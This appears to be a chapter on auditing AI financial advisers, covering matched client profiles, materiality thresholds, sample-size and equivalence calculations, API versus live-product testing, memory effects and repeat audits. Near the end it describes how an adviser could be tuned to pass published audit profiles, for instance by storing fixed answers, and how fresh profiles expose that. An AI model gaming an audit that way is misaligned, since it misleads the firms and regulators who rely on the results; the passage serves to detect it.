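For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar had trained testers pose as ordinary customers with retirement savings to invest and visit financial advisers. A 2010 draft by the same researchers describes 284 visits in the Boston area between April and August 2008. The researchers randomly gave each tester one of four portfolios. One had 30% in an industry that had just done well, another had 30% in the stock of the client's employer, the third held low-cost index funds and bonds, and the fourth was entirely in a bank deposit.

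Because of random assignment, a difference in advice between the groups probably came from the portfolios and not from the testers' manner. The testers followed a script and reported each visit on a standard form within 24 hours. They also sent in the adviser's business card so that the company running the visits could check that each one had taken place.

Advisers recommended actively managed funds in half of the visits and index funds in 7.5%. They were least supportive of the index portfolio, which was the most efficient of the four but earned them the least. Even so, after 200 of the 284 visits, the testers said they would return to that adviser with their own money.

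The study could not measure consistency in a single adviser. Testers made too few repeat visits to the same bank to separate one bank's habits from another's. In about 30% of visits, the adviser gave no specific advice until the client moved money to the firm. To avoid making advisers suspicious, the researchers also varied the amounts and the way testers presented their portfolios, so no two clients were exactly alike.

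Random assignment, a fixed script and a standard record, all used to audit human advisers, can also be used to audit AI. An auditor can present the same client to an LLM a hundred times in fresh sessions without arousing suspicion, which would be difficult with a human adviser. Bhattacharya and colleagues point out that researchers usually can't see the goals and finances that determine whether advice is good, but an auditor who invents the client knows them all.

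### The procedure

1. List the facts that may affect the advice, with a reason for each.
2. Build or sample client profiles, including borderline ones.
3. Run each prompt several times to measure the noise.
4. Change one detail at a time and compare the recommendations.
5. Replace the client's risk answer with the answer the same person gave on another date.
6. Repeat the audit after every model update.

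What counts as a fault depends on which client facts should affect the advice. In *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, Agliata and Hasso sorted nine client attributes into three groups. Risk tolerance, time horizon, goal and income should affect the advice, while gender and ethnicity should not. Age, marital status and employment may matter in some cases, and an auditor has to decide which cases before seeing any results.

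The auditor also has to decide whether a client's current holdings should affect the advice. Choukhmane and colleagues found that when market movements changed the share of a simulated person's money in stocks, the model's recommended share moved almost one-for-one with it. If Robin holds 60% in stocks and stocks rise by 25%, the share drifts to about 65%, and the model would tend to recommend roughly that. Tax and dealing costs are a reason to trade less, but Robin's goals and limit on losses haven't changed.

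An auditor can invent client profiles, take them from a household survey or collect prompts from real users. Invented profiles make it easy to separate the effects of age and income, but some describe kinds of people who are rare in real life. Survey households are realistic, though a survey may leave out the poorest clients. Real users' prompts show how the adviser handles missing facts, but they differ in many ways at once.

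Testing borderline profiles reveals failures that tests on average clients miss. Suppose the recommended stock share varies between runs with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, as in the reruns by Choukhmane and colleagues, and centres on the middle of the client's suitable range. Robin's range is 22 points wide, so about 9% of answers would fall outside it. If Robin could lose only 15% in a bad year, the range would shrink to 45–50%, and about 70% of answers would fall outside it. The auditor should report borderline profiles separately, because their failure rates overstate how often ordinary clients get unsuitable advice.

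The timing of the runs matters too. If an auditor sends all the men's prompts on Monday and all the women's on Thursday, any change in the advice caused by a silent model update on Wednesday will look like a gender gap. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, avoided this by waiting until every session was ready and then submitting the prompts within seconds of each other.

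| Test | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt repeated | Sampling variance and stray unsuitable answers | A bias that affects every run alike |
| One irrelevant detail changed | The effect of a name, label or phrase | Details nobody thought to change |
| One relevant fact changed | Advice that ignores a debt or a deadline | Whether the size of the response is right |
| A real person's two risk answers | The swing caused by unsteady answers | Whether the person had really changed their mind |
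| Users' own prompts | Gaps caused by what people mention or omit | Which difference between the prompts caused the gap |
| Same profiles after an update | Version drift | Changes that come and go between tests |
| Live product | Effects of memory, linked accounts and hidden instructions | Which of these caused a difference |

### Setting the threshold first

The audit needs a threshold for a material difference, and the easiest way to set one is to convert percentage points into money. For Robin, a three-point difference in stock share is $1,800. If stocks fell by 30%, the higher share would lose an extra $540. At the returns assumed earlier, the lower share would leave Robin with about $4,000 (3%) less at 67. A firm might decide that any smaller difference is immaterial for one client.

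A three-point threshold may be too generous for a gap between groups, because it would allow the 1.8-point gender gap that Foltyn and Olsson found. A firm could reasonably let one client's advice vary by five points between runs, but let men's and women's averages differ by only one point and allow no answer outside the suitable range. Staying within these limits would not be a defence to a discrimination claim.

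The auditor should set the threshold before seeing the results, because a firm that has already measured a gap of 4.2 points will tend to argue for a limit of five. The auditor also should not base the threshold on the model's own noise, because a more erratic adviser would then be held to a looser standard.

Bakshi and colleagues decided in advance that, in their clarifying-question test, the question had to change the average advice to clients with steady answers by less than three points. They first tried the method on 25 other households, for less than $4. A pilot like this also lets the auditor estimate the noise, which determines how many profiles the audit needs.

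### How many pairs to test

The calculation for matched pairs starts from the standard deviation of the paired differences, meaning how much the gap varies from one pair to the next. To detect an average gap:

pairs needed = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation ÷ gap)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. With a standard deviation of 8 points, detecting a 2-point gap takes (2.8 × 8 ÷ 2)², or about 126 pairs. Detecting a 1-point gap takes four times as many.

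Pairing greatly reduces the sample an auditor needs. If the auditor instead compared 126 men with 126 different women, and recommendations varied between clients with a standard deviation of 25 points, that variation would hide the gap. Detecting it would take about 2,450 people of each sex. The reduction is smaller when each result is simply right or wrong. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of models on a standard benchmark and found that a paired test typically needed fewer than half as many questions as an unpaired one.

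For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the model recommends any cryptocurrency, even paired tests need large samples. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs to find biases of 1.5 to 6 percentage points in models' decisions. It tested in stages, with stricter standards in the early stages, so that testing could stop early for a large bias without raising the risk of a false alarm.

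An auditor with a fixed budget has to choose between more profiles and more runs of each. Suppose a model's answers vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the true gap between its answers for men and women varies between profiles with a standard deviation of 3.7. The difference between two single answers then has a variance of 2 × 5² + 3.7², or about 64, and a standard deviation of about 8. Averaging five runs of every prompt lowers that standard deviation to about 4.9 and the number of pairs needed from 126 to 48. But it takes 480 requests, compared with 252 for running 126 pairs once.

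Testing more profiles is therefore a more efficient way to measure an average gap than repeating runs. Repeated runs are still necessary to distinguish noise from bias in any one client's advice and to catch rare failures. If 2% of answers to a profile are unsuitable, an auditor needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### Showing that a gap is small

Suppose an auditor tests only 20 pairs, finds no statistically significant gap between men and women, and reports equal treatment. If the true gap were 3 points and the standard deviation 8, an audit of that size would miss it more than 60% of the time. An adviser is more likely to pass a smaller audit because a real gap is harder to detect with fewer pairs. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that the usual significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect, but never evidence for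 it.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. It starts by assuming that the gap is at least as large as the threshold and asks whether the data rule this out, once for a gap in each direction. In practice the auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval for the average gap, and the adviser passes if the whole interval lies inside the threshold. When the true gap is zero:

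pairs needed = ((1.645 + 1.28) × standard deviation ÷ threshold)²

With a standard deviation of 8 and a threshold of 3 points, that gives about 61 pairs. This agrees with *Equivalence Tests*, which lists 108 observations in each of two independent groups for a threshold of 0.4 standard deviations. A paired design needs half the per-group number, or 54 pairs. Three points is 0.375 standard deviations, which is slightly tighter and so requires a few more pairs.

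The figure of 61 pairs is lower than the 126 above only because the threshold is 3 points instead of 2. It also assumes the best case, a true gap of zero. Showing that the gap is below 3 points takes about 99 pairs if the true gap is 1 point and nearly 400 if it is 2. A threshold of 1 point for group gaps requires about 550 pairs even when the model treats both groups exactly alike.

With 126 pairs, an average gap of 1.5 points is statistically significant, but its 90% interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.7, which is within a three-point limit. The auditor should report both that the gap is significant and that it is within the limit. A model can also fail when its measured gap is below the limit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 shifted by 2.8 points in the clarifying-question test, but it failed because the interval ran from 2.1 to 3.5, and the upper end exceeded three points.

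### Many tests and hidden opposites

An auditor who tests 20 irrelevant details, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if none of them affects the advice. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, detecting a 2-point gap then takes about 240 pairs instead of 126. Holm's method is a little less strict because it applies the full correction only to the strongest result and a progressively weaker one to each result after it.

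Correcting for multiple comparisons can make small effects harder to detect. According to *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of LLMs that stand in for survey respondents, a single test on 100 pairs could detect an effect of 0.28 standard deviations. After Holm's correction for every comparison between 37 models, the smallest detectable effect was 0.48. With a standard deviation of 8 points, the smallest detectable effect rises from 2.2 points to 3.8. Agliata and Hasso limited this loss of sensitivity by correcting separately within each of their three groups of attributes.

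Wang, Baumann and colleagues corrected for 63 comparisons using a milder method, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. This method suits a firm looking for problems to investigate, since the firm can retest each finding on new profiles. A regulator about to accuse a firm would want a stricter correction.

A claim of equal treatment on all 20 details doesn't need this correction, because the adviser has to pass every test. But a fair adviser may fail one by bad luck. If it has an 80% chance of passing each test with 61 pairs, its chance of passing all 20 is about 1%, assuming the tests are independent. Using about 125 pairs per test would raise its chance of passing all 20 to 80%.

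Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model recommends 6 percentage points less in stocks to women under 40 than to matching men, and 6 points more to women over 60. If the two age groups are the same size, the average gap is zero and the model passes an equivalence test. The auditor should therefore report gaps by age, wealth and risk level, using groups chosen beforehand.

Auditors can also detect errors that cancel out on average by counting large individual differences and comparing the count with the one for identical prompts. If answers vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, two runs of the same prompt differ by more than 10 points about 16% of the time. In the example with the cancelling errors, about 30% of the pairs of men and women would differ by that much, even though the average difference is zero.

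### The programming interface and the live product

Most of the audits described so far used an application programming interface (API), which lets software send text directly to a model. Customers use an app, where the provider adds standing instructions, and sometimes memory and account data, before the model receives the question. API tests are cheap, fast and easy to control, but the advice they record may differ somewhat from what customers receive.

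Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent the same benchmark questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the chat product. The API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time in the chat product, so the chat product was about 1.7 times as likely to switch between a right and a wrong answer on a rerun. For GPT 5.4 Thinking, it was about 2.6 times as likely.

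The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the product. Adding published versions of the providers' standing instructions lowered the API's consistency to about the product's level but did not close the gap in accuracy. Changing the temperature had no detectable effect, and changing the amount of reasoning had little. The study used general questions with right answers, and the researchers could not confirm that the API and the product ran the same version of each model. The gap may be larger or smaller for financial advice, so an auditor has to measure it.

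*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested how memory affects AI advice on 100 everyday decisions about money, health, law and other matters. Adding one line to memory, saying that the user prefers short and simple answers, raised the share of replies that left out a critical point from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an older, small model. For GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the two steadiest models in the test, the share rose from 4% to 12% and 14%, respectively. Most of the incomplete replies gave no sign that anything was missing.

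The stored line also led some models to decide for the user. When a choice depended on personal priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 38% of replies, but in almost none when memory was neutral. Robin, who once asked for a short recipe, could therefore get only a figure for the stock share, while Sam gets the same figure with a warning about losses. An audit run without stored memory would miss this difference.

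Memory can also go out of date. *MemEvoBench* (2026) lists financial errors caused by outdated memory, including an assistant that tells a parent who has just returned to work after having a baby to keep investing $650 a month as planned, without asking whether anything has changed. An auditor can vary memory like any other detail by giving two otherwise matching clients different stored notes, such as an old salary for one and the current salary for the other.

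In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini to paste the same questions into their own accounts. Asked which companies to recommend, the API version named Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% for the users' accounts. Giving the API version a short invented description of the user made its answers about as varied as those from real accounts, and often more so. The models are now old, but invented user descriptions remain a cheap partial substitute for real accounts.

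Long conversations are harder to test. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) used 56 conversations of 20 turns to test whether two ChatGPT models encouraged delusions, through the API and in the app. GPT-4o behaved worse through the API than in the app, and GPT-5 behaved slightly better, so no fixed adjustment could convert API results into app results. One API model also reversed its behaviour within two months under the same name.

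A tester can play the client from a fixed fact sheet and give each fact only when the adviser asks for it. This shows whether the adviser asks every client about debts and loss limits. Kirgis and colleagues had another LLM play the user, which is quicker, but that LLM's replies also vary, which adds noise.

A sensible compromise is to run the full audit through the API and repeat a small part of it in the live product. An audit of 300 profiles takes 16,500 requests if each profile has an original and ten altered versions and each version is run five times. At the average price Bakshi and colleagues paid, this would cost about $35, though long prose replies would cost more. In the live product, Wang, Baumann and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours. At that pace, the full audit would take two weeks without a break, while a check of 126 pairs would fit into two three-hour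 windows.

### Repeat audits and tuning to the test

A firm should repeat the full audit after every announced update. To catch unannounced updates, it can also run 126 standard profiles every week. Each run costs about 26 cents and can detect a 2-point shift in average advice. At the 5% level, 52 weekly tests will produce two or three false alarms a year, so the firm should confirm any shift on new profiles before it acts.

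Bakshi and colleagues raise another risk about their own audit, which comes from repeating the same profiles. A company could tune its adviser to do well on those profiles without improving the advice that real clients get, most crudely by storing a fixed answer for each published profile. The researchers therefore recommend that firms test the adviser on their own returning clients, whose two risk answers no outsider can publish in advance.

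An outside auditor can publish the method for generating profiles and draw new profiles for each audit. Including a few old profiles is useful because a model whose advice swings by 3 points on published profiles and 12 points on new ones has probably been fitted to the published ones. A firm can check itself the same way by withholding some profiles from the staff who adjust the model.

### Access for outsiders

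Anyone can buy API access to a general model, so researchers can audit it without permission. A licensed adviser such as Era is harder to audit, because an auditor may have to open accounts under real names and perhaps deposit money, much as the Boston advisers wanted funds before they would give specific advice. Wang, Baumann and colleagues warn that tests of live products rely on automated browsing, which providers' terms of service may restrict even for research. Wang, Ho and Koyejo ask companies to give researchers anonymised or synthetic user profiles and to explain how personalisation works.

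Regulators are in a better position because they can require a licensed firm to answer questions. A firm could make the audit easier by giving them a test version of its adviser with the same instructions, memory and account connections as the live one. Regulators would still need to send some of the test profiles through the live service, in case the two versions differ.

### What the report should contain

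An audit report is evidence that a firm had good grounds to trust its adviser, which suitability rules require. A reader outside the firm must be able to check it, so it should contain:

- the model's exact version, the dates of the tests, the settings, and whether the prompts went through the API or the live product
- the facts that may affect advice, with reasons, and how the auditor chose the profiles
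- the thresholds and the analysis plan, with proof that they predate the results
- the number of requests, refusals, unreadable replies and repeated attempts
- every comparison, with its confidence interval, including those that found nothing
- results for subgroups and borderline clients, and every answer outside a suitable range
- what the firm changed afterwards, and the results of the retest

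An audit should report refusals, because an adviser that tells some clients what share to hold in stocks but declines to tell others is treating them differently. It should also report its own errors. Bakshi and colleagues disclose that they gave the models a risk rating one point too high in a first run of 7,182 requests, and they published the faulty answers alongside the corrected ones. Auditors can guard against such mistakes with little effort by reading a few finished prompts before each run.

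The audit report covers the adviser's behaviour on test clients, so it can't show that Robin's recommendation was suitable. In a dispute, it helps show whether the firm knew how often its adviser strayed from the suitable range. The firm's record of the advice Robin received shows whether that advice fell outside the range.
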